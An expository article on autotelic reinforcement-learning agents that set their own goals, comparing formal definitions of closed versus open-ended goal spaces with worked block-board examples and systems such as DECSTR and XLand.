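# Closed and Open-Ended Goal Spaces in Agents That Set Their Own Goals

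## What does it mean for an agent to set its own goals?

An autotelic agent is a learning program that generates its own goals and computes its own rewards for reaching them. The word combines the Greek for self (*auto*) and end or goal (*telos*). Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) proposed the term in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* for methods that had developed at the intersection of developmental robotics, which builds robots partly to model how children learn, and reinforcement learning, which trains programs through reward. They begin their survey by remarking that people invent their own problems and judge for themselves when they have solved them, while most learning programs work on tasks that an engineer wrote.

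In practice, a program that sets its own goals draws a goal from a probability distribution over possible goals, acts for a while, and then runs a function that scores the result against that goal. This process is simpler than the phrase "setting its own goals" may suggest. A designer may supply the distribution, the possible goals and the scoring function, or the program may learn some of them.

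### From one reward to many goals

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment (for a robot arm, the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects on the table), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to maximize the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is a trajectory. In the standard set-up the agent receives rewards only for what it did and has no access to the reward function, so it cannot work out what the same behaviour would have earned under a different reward function.

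A policy trained this way learns only one task, so an arm that has learned to push a box to the left edge of a table has to start again for the right edge. Colas and colleagues trace the solution to work by Kaelbling in 1993 and then to Horde, a 2011 architecture that learned a separate estimate of future reward for each goal but trained all of them on shared experience. In 2015 Schaul and co-workers replaced the separate estimates with a single neural network that takes both the current state and the current goal as input, and found that what it learned about some goals carried over to new ones. A policy that takes both inputs is called a goal-conditioned policy. Engineers still wrote the list of goals and the reward for each one in these systems.

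Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). The goal embedding, z_g, is a compact description of what the agent is trying to achieve, and the goal-achievement function, R_g, scores a state or trajectory against that description. For example, in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to move a box to a chosen place. Here, z_g is the three coordinates of the box's target position, and R_g returns 0 if the box is within a fixed tolerance of that position and −1 otherwise.

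A goal needs both an embedding, z_g, and a reward function that determines what counts as reaching it. For example, three coordinates can specify where a box should go, but not how close it must get. If the designer tightens the tolerance from five centimetres to five millimetres, z_g stays the same, but the agent faces a different and much harder goal. The coordinates also don't specify where the arm should end up. In code, one goal-conditioned reward function usually serves for all goals, taking the embedding as an extra input. Colas and colleagues write it R_G(· | z_g).

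Colas and colleagues adapt their definition of a goal from psychology, where Elliot and Fryer describe a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism commits itself to approaching or avoiding. In the program, commitment means only that the goal's embedding stays fixed for the episode and feeds into the policy at every step, so that it changes what the agent does. This definition doesn't guarantee that the agent can reach the goal. Colas and colleagues use a separate word, skill, for a goal together with a policy for reaching it.

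### The autotelic loop

The survey describes the procedure as a loop. The agent begins with an empty memory, an untrained policy, a scoring function, a goal space (the set of goals it can set for itself) and a sampler that picks goals from that space. At the start of each episode, the environment resets and the agent observes the initial state, such as the positions of the box and the gripper. The sampler then draws a goal embedding, such as a position twenty centimetres to the right of the box. The agent follows the goal-conditioned policy until the episode ends, and it stores every transition (a state, an action and the next state) in memory.

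After the episode, the agent learns from a batch of transitions drawn from its whole memory, not only from the latest episode. It attaches a goal to each transition, often a different goal from the one it was pursuing at the time. It then runs the scoring function on each transition and its attached goal to compute the internal rewards, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses to improve the policy. Finally, the agent updates its goal representation, scoring function and sampler, and the loop starts again. In simple systems, the designer has fixed some of these parts, so they don't change.

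The agent never receives an external reward. The formal model of the environment consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a distribution of starting states, with no reward function.

Hindsight relabelling attaches new goals to old transitions. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) give the example of a learner that tries to push an object to the right but pushes it to the left by mistake. It makes no progress on its goal but learns something about pushing left. Hindsight relabelling uses that experience by treating what the trajectory achieved as if it had been the goal.

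Andrychowicz and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm that works with deep neural networks. After an episode, it stores each transition with the original goal and then again with one or more substitutes. In the simplest version, the substitute is the goal that the final state satisfies. Swapping goals is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the environment responds to them. A shove that sent the box left would have done so whatever the goal. The method requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from behaviour that its current policy did not produce. *GCHR* (2025), a more recent paper on goal-conditioned learning, gives a more general rule that allows the substitute goal to come from any later state in the same trajectory.

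The smallest experiment in "Hindsight Experience Replay" shows why relabelling helps. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a randomly drawn target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that wanders among them will practically never reach the target. Every reward it receives is −1, which gives it nothing to learn from. A standard deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action, solved the task only up to 13 bits. The same network with relabelling solved it up to 50. This toy task suits the method well, since every row the agent reaches is itself a valid goal, but rewards so rare that the agent never receives them are also common in robotics.

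To relabel, the agent must be able to run the scoring function for any goal on any stored transition, which the standard set-up does not allow. It also needs a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. Andrychowicz and colleagues consider this second requirement mild, and it is when goals are coordinates, because the agent can read off the box's position. When goals are sentences, relabelling requires an additional mechanism to produce a true description of what happened.

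### What the agent learns and what the designer supplies

Besides the policy, Colas and colleagues list four things that such an agent may learn or that a designer may hand to it:

- the goal embeddings, or how to compress a goal into z_g;
- the support, or the part of the goal space from which the agent's generator can actually draw (for the arm, perhaps only points on the table and within reach);
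- the sampling distribution over that support, which determines how often the agent practises each goal, and which may favour goals with high learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate;
- the scoring function.

The survey counts an architecture as autotelic if the agent selects its own goals, even when a designer has supplied the embeddings, the support and the scoring function. A robot arm that draws target coordinates uniformly at random from a rectangle its programmer specified therefore qualifies. This standard is looser than the one in the survey's introduction, where autotelic agents are motivated to "represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals". *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) uses the word in a similarly permissive way, for goal-conditioned agents that choose which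 goal to pursue in an environment without rewards.

With a bar this low, whether a system counts as autotelic can depend on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Colas and colleagues give the example of Agent57, a game-playing system that selects, at the start of each training episode, a parameter that balances the reward from its environment against an internally generated one. Its developers did not describe this parameter as a goal, but Colas and colleagues read it as a goal embedding. Once they count the selection mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic without any change to its code. One can therefore tell little from the label alone about what a system could come to aim for.

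A better guide is how many of the four parts the agent learns. The survey's table classifies 27 approaches that sample their own goals. Twelve rely on embeddings and scoring functions that a designer wrote, nine learn embeddings but keep a ready-made scoring function, and only six learn both. The table is several years old and newer systems would change the counts, but *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) still describes building agents that can learn to represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals as a major open challenge. A goal space is open-ended, rather than closed, if the agent can keep adding goals that were not in it before, and an agent that learns all four parts may still be unable to do this.

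### Curiosity rewards and instruction followers

Two neighbouring kinds of agent share much of this machinery, and both regularly turn up in discussions of autonomy.

Curiosity methods also generate reward inside the agent, but they involve no goals. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), a module predicts features of what comes next, and its prediction error becomes a reward. The policy maximises the sum of this reward and any reward from the environment. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) removed the environment's reward and trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 standard test environments, including the Atari games. The agents did surprisingly well by the games' own scores, so curiosity can produce competent behaviour without any goal representation. The paper also reports that the method is limited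 in environments with randomness, where some prediction error remains however much the agent learns.

Curious and autotelic agents differ in what they have after training. A curious agent has one policy that tends toward whatever its model predicts badly. That policy takes no goal as input, so a person can't give the agent coordinates and have it move a box there. An autotelic agent has a goal-conditioned policy and a goal space, so a person can pick a goal from that space and test the agent on it. Colas and colleagues, following a typology by Oudeyer and Kaplan, call curiosity rewards knowledge-based because they concern how well the agent predicts. They call rewards for reaching self-generated goals competence-based because these concern what the agent can control.

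Instruction followers pursue goals that someone else provides. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the usual setup for agents built on large language models. The agent receives a task as a sentence, chooses each action based on that sentence and the history so far, and gets a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. Formally, this is very close to the autotelic loop. It has a goal, a policy that depends on the goal, and a function R(τ, g) that scores the trajectory τ against the goal g, but it has no sampler to choose the goals. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) makes the same distinction between goals that others provide and goals that the agent generates. Colas and colleagues point out that one can often turn the first kind of system into the second by moving the goal generator inside the agent.

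Recent systems do something like this with language models, and they are harder to classify. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that follows language instructions in three-dimensional virtual worlds. In a further stage of training, Google's Gemini model proposed tasks suited to the current situation and scored the agent's attempts, and the agent then trained on those scored attempts. If the agent is only the part that acts, it is still following instructions, now written by a model, but if it also includes the task setter and the scorer, it is autotelic by the survey's standard.

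These designs rely on a language model to choose which problems are worth practicing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) notes that earlier work assumed such choices would match people's without comparing the two directly. Its own comparison found that they differ.

In all of these systems, a designer also decided that there would be a goal-setting step. The autotelic loop contains a line that draws a goal, and the agent executes that line every episode without ever coming to want a goal. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) examines whether goal-setting arises without such a step. It places language-model agents in a simulated world without prompting them to generate tasks, experiment or play, and observes whether they do so anyway. When goal-setting is built in, the range of goals an agent can set depends on the form in which it writes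 them down.

### Four ways of writing a goal down

A goal can be a target state or a fixed condition on states, such as the coordinates where the box should end up. It can be a point in a latent embedding, a short numerical code that a neural network learns for observations such as camera images. It can be a sentence, such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", scored by a judge (a model that checks whether a trajectory satisfies the sentence). Or it can be a small program that takes in what the agent did and returns a score.

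## When is a goal space closed, and when is it open-ended?

A goal space is closed when the designer fixes every possible goal in advance by choosing the representation, generator and scoring function. It is open-ended when the agent can keep adding goals without any change by the designer. This distinction has little to do with size, since a closed space can be infinite and a space that is still growing can be small.

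### Infinite, unbounded and growing

Suppose a robot's goals are the points in a square drawn on a table. There are infinitely many, because another point lies between any two. They all lie within the square's edges, so the space is bounded. It is also fixed, since the designer decided which points belong to it by drawing the square. The robot could visit a new point every second for as long as it runs, and every goal it set would be one the designer had already allowed.

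A goal space can be unbounded and still be closed. If each goal is to count up to some whole number N, there is no largest goal, so the space is unbounded as well as infinite. But the rule "any whole number" fixes which goals belong to the space, just as the square did.

A growing space, on the other hand, can be finite at every moment. An agent that starts with five goals and adds one a week has 57 after a year. Whether its space is open-ended depends on where the new goals come from. If the agent picks them from all sentences of at most ten words over a vocabulary that its designer supplied, the list can grow only until those sentences run out. The designer could in principle have listed them all beforehand, so the space is closed even though the agent's list grows.

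### Three blocks on a board

In a small world, the possible arrangements can be counted. For example, a board of 10 by 10 cells might hold a red, a green and a blue block, with at most one block per cell. The red block can be in any of 100 cells, the green block in any of the remaining 99 and the blue block in any of the remaining 98, so there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 arrangements. In one move, the agent picks up a block and puts it down in one of the 97 empty cells, so it always has 3 × 97 = 291 possible moves.

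The simplest goals are exact arrangements, and there are 970,200 of those. A goal can also leave something open, as "the red block is in the top row" does. Any yes-or-no goal about the final state amounts to a set of arrangements, the ones that count as success. Each arrangement is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2^970,200 such goals, a number with 292,060 digits. (Two of them are useless, the one that nothing satisfies and the one that everything does.)

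Other goals concern the route, such as moving the blue block before the red one, and each is a set of trajectories. If an episode lasts ten moves and each move has a predictable effect, there are 970,200 × 291^10 trajectories, or about 4 × 10^30. The number of yes-or-no goals is 2 raised to that power, which is still finite.

The number of goals stays finite even if the language for describing them is unlimited. English has no longest sentence, so it can describe what might happen on the board in infinitely many ways. But "the red block is left of the blue one" and "the blue block is right of the red one" accept exactly the same outcomes, and there are only finitely many sets of outcomes. Beyond some point, every new sentence must restate an old goal. A graded score can in principle take infinitely many values, but a computer stores numbers to a fixed precision, so the total is still finite.

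### Expressed, proposed, scored and reached

These totals are upper limits, and a given agent may stay far below them. Which goals it can express, propose, score correctly and reach are separate questions.

A hypothetical agent on the board writes each goal as three target cells, so it can express all 970,200 exact arrangements. Its sampler only draws targets with every block in the left half, so it can propose 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 of them. The agent has only learned to move the red block, and the other two sit somewhere in the left half. It can therefore reach 48 of the goals it can propose, one for each cell in the left half that the green and blue blocks leave free. It scores its attempts with a camera that cannot distinguish green from blue, so it can also wrongly score another 48 goals as reached, the same targets with green and blue swapped.

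A goal space is only as open as the most limited of the relevant sets of goals, such as those the agent can propose or those it can reach. If the designer replaced the coordinates with English but left the sampler unchanged, the agent would still propose the same 117,600 goals. A better camera would remove the false successes but would not make any more goals reachable.

The four sets don't nest neatly. While exploring, the agent will sometimes put the red block in the right half, and hindsight relabelling lets it learn from that, so it can learn to reach arrangements that its sampler never proposes. The set of proposed goals is therefore the relevant one for judging what the agent might aim for when left alone, while what a person could get it to do depends on the set of goals it can reach.

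### What is left of "unbounded"

The finite-world argument depends on episodes having a fixed length. Without that limit, even the same board can allow infinitely many goals. An agent that kept a record of its whole life could aim to build some arrangement for the hundredth time, then for the hundred-and-first, and so on without end. But its memory would have to grow with the number of repetitions, and repeating the same task is not what people usually want from an open-ended learner.

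A finite goal space may still be open-ended in practice if it is too large to exhaust. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, separates effective from theoretical open-endedness, a distinction he takes from Banzhaf and co-workers. At one goal per second, an agent would get through all 970,200 exact arrangements in a little over eleven days, but it would never get through the 2^970,200 sets of arrangements. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* treats life on Earth the same way. Any biosphere is finite, and the chemistry of life on Earth has stayed largely the same for about four billion years, yet evolution shows no clear sign of running out of new forms.

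Researchers disagree over whether this kind of novelty should count as open-ended. Taylor distinguishes exploratory novelty, which the current description of a system already covers, from expansive novelty, which changes the description but keeps its concepts, and transformational novelty, which brings in a new concept. A creature with longer legs is exploratory, and the first flying creature is transformational. Taylor counts an endless supply of exploratory novelty as open-endedness, because the space may be immense, but Banzhaf and co-workers did not. An agent that keeps finding new sets of arrangements on the board would therefore be open-ended by Taylor's standard but not by theirs.

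In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) argue that "unbounded" is not well defined for a finite system, because a finite deterministic system that nothing disturbs must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from there. If a fixed rule determined each arrangement of the blocks from the one before, the board would start repeating within 970,200 steps. Adams and colleagues therefore compare a system that interacts with its surroundings to an equivalent isolated system. They call the interacting system unbounded if its states, or the rules that govern them, go longer without repeating than the isolated system could. They also require innovation, meaning a sequence of states that no isolated system with a fixed rule would follow. A finite system can meet these criteria because it only has to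 outlast the isolated system's finite repeat time, but something outside it must keep disturbing it.

*PEPA* (2026) applies this criterion to an autonomous agent in the physical world and argues that the agent qualifies if it generates an unbounded sequence of distinct goals and never follows the same trajectory for two of them. That premise is hard to satisfy, and no agent can satisfy it on the board, where ten-move episodes allow only a finite number of trajectories.

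The world might be much bigger than a board. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as a finite machine running inside an environment with infinitely many possible states. The environment always has more capacity than any agent within it, so by the paper's measure an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. The number of possible outcomes is now unlimited, but the agent is still finite and has a limited number of internal codes for goals. To keep setting new goals, it would need codes that refer to something outside itself, as "copy the pattern in front of you" does.

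### New to an observer

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, define an open-ended process rather than an open-ended space. A process produces tokens over time, which can be goals, policies or anything else. An observer considers the process open-ended if, after any time t, it will still produce a token that is new to that observer. A goal-conditioned learning problem is open-ended if its goals come from such a process.

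The definition requires new tokens to keep appearing forever, so the number of distinct tokens must eventually pass any limit. Sigaud and colleagues conclude that a process with a finite set of distinct goals cannot be open-ended, although they grant that it might look open-ended over an agent's finite life.

Whether a goal generator on the board is open-ended depends on how the observer counts goals. If two goals are the same whenever they accept the same outcomes, no generator on the board is open-ended. An observer who counts each distinct sentence as a separate goal would disagree, because the agent can always write a longer sentence. Both conclusions are valid because the definition allows any choice of observer.

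The definition also admits some processes that few people would call open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues give the examples of an agent that counts to ever higher numbers and one that aims for speeds ever closer to its maximum without reaching it. Both produce new goals forever inside a space that the designer fixed, so an agent can pass this test with a closed goal space. One remedy they suggest is a stricter observer, who demands interestingly new goals. The other is what they call a second-order problem, in which one open-ended process generates new goal spaces and another generates goals within each of them. The second remedy comes closer to what "open-ended" means for a goal space, but they concede that a process could produce trivial goal spaces too.

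Nobody can watch an agent forever, so one proposed test is to plot how many new goals it has found and extrapolate. If the curve levels off, the agent is not open-ended. This test could easily mislead. Suppose the agent draws exact arrangements of the board at random. After 10,000 draws it will have seen about 9,950 different ones, and the curve will look almost straight. The levelling-off only becomes obvious after several hundred thousand draws.

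### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, also rely on an observer, but say more precisely what counts as new. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, and the observer keeps a statistical model that predicts later artifacts from earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error when it predicts artifact T having seen only the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

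- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stopped learning at time t would always find something harder to predict further on.
- **Learnability:** for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

Their standard example is a television that shows random noise. Once an observer has learned the distribution of the noise, no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the frames are no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the frames may be novel again, but they are not learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

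An agent that draws exact arrangements uniformly at random is like the noisy television. Once the observer has learned the distribution, its prediction loss stays at about 19.9 bits per target. A curriculum that moves from placing one block to placing two and then three could seem open-ended for a time. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, partly because the space of tasks was not rich enough.

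Taken literally, the definition does not exclude every agent on the board over an infinite horizon. Suppose an agent chooses at random between just two targets, A and B, and the probability of B keeps rising from 10% towards 40% without ever reaching it. Suppose also that the observer's estimate keeps pace with the current probability, and that error is the usual logarithmic loss. B is always the less expected target, so if the observer stopped learning at any point, its average error would keep rising as B became more common. A later estimate also predicts any given future choice better than an earlier one. Both conditions therefore hold forever with only two goals, because the definition sets no minimum on how much the error has to rise.

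An alternative version in the paper's appendix avoids this. It measures novelty by the length of the code the observer needs to describe an artifact. With finitely many goals, one of the goals still to come must have the longest code, so the length cannot keep rising. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under appropriate conditions, but this agent satisfies the original version and not the alternative.

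Their definition can apply to things other than goals. They consider AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, open-ended for human experts because during training it produced policies that those experts found surprising and could learn from. But Go has a finite board and fixed rules, and AlphaGo's only goal was to win. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in AlphaGo's play. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition and notes that whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer.

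### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

For Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, novelty and learnability miss something important. An agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without acquiring any information that helps it do better. They work with bandits, which are simple environments where the agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward that depends on an unknown parameter θ. Their central quantity is the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ, the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to choose an action with expected reward of at least ρ:

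B_ρ = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its rewards, averaged over time, grow in proportion to the time it has spent there. No environment with a finite set of actions qualifies, because choosing one of |𝒜| actions takes at most log |𝒜| bits of information. If the agent's only action were to choose one of the 970,200 arrangements, the limit would be about 20 bits. If it chose a set of arrangements instead, the limit would still be finite, at 970,200 bits.

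Infinitely many actions are not enough either. If their average rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the average bit-equivalent grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Zhu and Van Roy construct a bandit that meets the definition. The agent faces an infinite row of switches and may turn on any finite number of them. Each switch has a fixed value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so about 16% are worth turning on, and there are always more to find. An algorithm that considers only a fixed, finite number of switches fails in this environment. This is the most exact of the recent definitions, but it concerns a learner with a given reward. The reward function stays the same even though the learning never ends, so the definition can't be used to tell whether an agent's goals are open-ended.

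In other recent proposals, open-endedness depends on whether an agent can change the terms of its own descriptions. *A Matter of Time* (2026) calls an agent adaptive if it only adjusts parameters within a fixed set of states, and open-ended if it can change the variables and rules by which it decides what is relevant. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company GaiaLogic, make a related argument in a speculative preprint, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*. They claim that an agent that forms new purposes only by combining old ones with Boolean operations (and, or, not) eventually runs out of new purposes, and that it needs new spaces of meaning to grow further.

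Suppose an agent on the board has two conditions, "the red block is in the left half" and "the blue block is in the top row". These sort the arrangements into four classes. Each goal the agent can build from them accepts some classes and rejects the rest, so there are 2^4 = 16 goals. A third, independent condition raises this to 256. New concepts therefore open the space for a while, but twenty well-chosen conditions are enough to tell all 970,200 arrangements apart, and after that no further condition on the final state adds a goal. Hegelich and colleagues themselves argue that no architecture with a fixed state description, update rule and starting condition can keep generating information that was not implicit in it, and they count physical systems as fixed in this sense.

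In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) write about a language-model agent that sets its own tasks. They state that "there is no absolute open-endedness", because architecture, objectives and environment constrain every system. They are interested in an agent whose implementation is bounded but whose behaviour appears unbounded. This is a sensible position for finite machines, but how an agent appears depends on who watches it and for how long. The engineer who wrote the sampler for the blocks knows that it never proposes a target in the right half, while a visitor might need an hour to notice. A bound on the implementation also does not show how much of the space within it an agent will use. For the agent that can only move the red block, the bound is 970,200 exact arrangements, but it can reach only 48 of the goals it sets.

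## What can an agent aim for when its goals are target states or fixed conditions?

The oldest way to write down a goal is as a target for some measurable features of the world. The designer chooses a function φ that turns each state s into a few numbers, such as the three coordinates of a box. The goal embedding z_g is a point in the same feature space, and the reward depends on the distance D between φ(s) and z_g. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* gives two usual forms. The dense reward is

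R(s | z_g) = −α · D(φ(s), z_g),

where α is a positive constant that sets the scale. The thresholded reward is

R(s | z_g) = 1 if D(φ(s), z_g) < ε, and 0 otherwise,

where ε is the tolerance.

Suppose a box is 20 centimetres from its target and the arm pushes it until it is 12 centimetres away. With α = 1 per centimetre, the dense reward rises from −20 to −12. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the thresholded reward is 0 before and after. The dense reward gives the agent feedback at every step, but it can also discourage a necessary detour. If a wall stands between the box and the target, the arm may have to push the box further away to get round it, which lowers the reward. An agent that hasn't discovered the way round may learn to hold the box against the wall. The thresholded reward doesn't penalise the detour, but an agent that never reaches the target by chance gets no reward.

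Two methods made such goals practical for neural networks. Schaul and co-workers introduced the universal value function approximator, a single network that takes the goal as an input. Hindsight experience replay makes up for missing rewards by relabelling failed attempts with goals they did reach.

The choice of φ determines what a goal can be about. If φ returns only the box's position, the agent can't aim to turn the box upside down or to leave the gripper open. Designers usually pick the features by hand, although a neural network can also learn them from camera images.

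### One arrangement at a time

On the ten-by-ten board with three blocks, φ returns the three cells that the blocks occupy. This gives 970,200 goals, and exactly one arrangement satisfies each. "Any two blocks touching" (sharing an edge) is not one of them, because 102,936 arrangements satisfy it.

The agent could still pick one of those arrangements as its target, and reaching it would make two blocks touch. But the agent would get no credit for reaching any of the other 102,935. If the red and green blocks touched at the start, it would separate them to build the particular pair it had picked.

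A looser tolerance doesn't solve this. Allowing each block to be one cell away from its target only adds arrangements similar to the original, whereas two blocks can touch anywhere on the board. A tolerance wide enough to include every touching pair would let each block be in any cell, so every arrangement would count as success.

If φ returned the distances between the blocks instead of their positions, the agent could aim for "red and green one cell apart" anywhere on the board, but it could no longer aim to put a block in a particular corner.

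### Seven situations, 128 goals

A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the state. Suppose the designer supplies three: red and green share an edge, green and blue share an edge, and red and blue share an edge. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in 2^3 = 8 ways, but only seven can occur, because all three pairs can't touch at once. If the cells alternate between black and white like a chessboard, two blocks that share an edge are always on cells of different colours, but at least two of the three blocks must be on cells of the same colour.

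The seven situations cover very different numbers of arrangements. The situation in which no blocks touch covers 867,264. Each of the three situations in which exactly one pair touches covers 33,344, and each of the three in which exactly two pairs touch, one for each possible middle block, covers 968.

A yes-or-no goal built from these predicates is met in some subset of the seven situations, so there are 2^7 = 128 distinct goals. As before, these include one that is never met and one that is always met. "Any two blocks touching" is now easy to express, since it is met in every situation except the one where no pair touches.

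There are far fewer predicate goals than target states, and the two spaces have no goal in common. Each predicate goal that can succeed accepts at least 968 arrangements, while each target state is a single arrangement.

The predicates distinguish only seven situations, but they yield 128 goals because the agent may combine situations with "or". If it had to choose a single situation, it would have only seven goals. Likewise, an agent that could accept any set of target states would have all 2^970,200 possible goals about the final state. But it would have to write "any two blocks touching" as a list of 102,936 arrangements, while with the predicates it could use a formula with three terms.

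Neither target states nor fixed conditions can express a goal about the route, such as moving the blue block before the red one, because both orders can end in the same arrangement. Colas and colleagues note that the approaches in their survey all judge success from a single state, which excludes goals like "jump twice". A designer can work around this by adding a feature that records some history, such as the difference between the current state and the first one, but has to think of that feature in advance.

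### DECSTR: 512 configurations on paper, 35 in practice

*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) introduces DECSTR, an autotelic agent with predicate goals. DECSTR controls a simulated robot arm at a table with three blocks. Three of its nine predicates describe whether a pair of blocks is close together, and the other six describe whether one block is above another, with two per pair because the order matters. A goal assigns true or false to all nine predicates, and the agent rewards itself when the current scene matches.

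Nine yes-or-no answers give 2^9 = 512 configurations, but most of them are physically impossible, such as red above green and green above red at once. The arm can reach 35, including stacks and pyramids, and DECSTR learned to reach them all. Each of its goals is a single configuration, so DECSTR doesn't use the "or" that turned seven situations into 128 goals.

DECSTR starts with no goals and can only choose configurations it has already experienced, so its list of goals grows during training, much as an open-ended agent's would. But the nine predicates and the physics of the table fixed the 35 possible goals before training began. According to Akakzia and colleagues, one advantage of predicates is that the engineer does not have to predict which behaviours are possible or write a reward for each one. This saves work, and it also means that a designer can close a goal space without knowing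 which goals it contains.

The agent had help discovering goals. After it had explored alone for a period, a simulated "social partner" began setting up the scene with a stack of two blocks in 21% of episodes and a stack of three in 9%, and put a block in the gripper half the time. The agent did significantly worse without this help. If an agent only proposes what it has seen, the starting scenes partly determine which goals it can propose.

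To decide what to practise, DECSTR sorts its known goals into five buckets by when it discovered them, on the assumption that it finds easier goals earlier. It draws from bucket i with probability

P_i = (1 − C_i) · |LP_i| / Σ_j (1 − C_j) · |LP_j|,

where C_i is the recent success rate and LP_i is the learning progress, measured as the recent success rate minus the earlier one. A bucket with 50% success and a gain of 10 percentage points gets five times the weight of a bucket with 90% success and the same gain. Because the formula uses the absolute value, the agent also returns to goals that it is forgetting. Choosing goals uniformly instead led to significantly worse results.

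The same paper compared these goals with target coordinates. A second agent received a configuration, sampled block positions that would satisfy it and tried to move each block to its position. This agent also mastered all 35 configurations, and it reached 95% success after about 708,000 episodes, compared with 1,238,000 for DECSTR. Akakzia and colleagues suggest that hindsight relabelling gives a denser learning signal when goals are coordinates. However, DECSTR moved the blocks about 26 centimetres less in total and finished about 13 steps sooner, because it could use the nearest suitable arrangement, while the second agent had to move the blocks to the positions it had sampled.

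DECSTR could also combine goals when a person gave the instructions. After the arm had learned its skills, Akakzia and colleagues trained a second network to turn any of 102 simple sentences, such as "get red above green", into matching configurations. The agent followed single instructions 89% of the time on the first attempt and 99% within five, because it could switch to another matching configuration after a failure. For random combinations of instructions with "and", "or" and "not", the figures were 74% and 94%. The arm still pursued one complete configuration at a time.

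### Five blocks

The share of configurations that are physically reachable shrinks as blocks are added, from about 7% with three blocks to less than 0.01% with five. Akakzia and Sigaud (2022), in *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks*, used the same two kinds of predicate on five blocks. This takes 30 predicates, which allow 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) configurations. Roughly 75,000 of them are physically reachable.

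The best agents trained on predicate goals and the best trained on target positions both levelled off at about 75% success, but they failed in different ways. With predicates, the best agents mastered every class of goal in the test except stacks of four and five blocks. They earned a reward for each correctly placed block, and learned to assemble the upper part of a stack first and then lift it onto the base. An arm can lift two blocks that way but not three. With target positions, the best agents sometimes completed every kind of stack, including five blocks, but never became fully reliable. Their skills also transferred less well from easy goals to hard ones than with predicates.

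The two 75% success rates aren't directly comparable, because the predicate test covered 264 goals and the position test 120, with different classes in each. The agents with target positions also started a fifth of their episodes with blocks already stacked, and their success rate fell to about 50% without this. The agents with predicate goals never had such help. The comparison of transfer is more informative than the overall scores, and it favours predicates. The 264 predicate test goals are also a small sample of the 75,000 reachable configurations, drawn from classes that don't cover the whole space.

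### XLand and its successors

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built a much larger goal space from the same components. XLand is a family of simulated three-dimensional worlds in which up to three players move around and handle cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. The designers supplied four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) and their negations. Applying these to objects, players and floors gives about 200 predicates.

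A goal in XLand is a list of options, each of which is a list of predicates that must hold together. "Hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent" has two options with two predicates each. If φ_ij is 1 when predicate j of option i holds and 0 otherwise, the reward at each step is

r_g(s) = max_i min_j φ_ij(s),

which is 1 when at least one option holds in full. Formulas of this kind can express any combination of the predicates, as with the 128 goals on the board.

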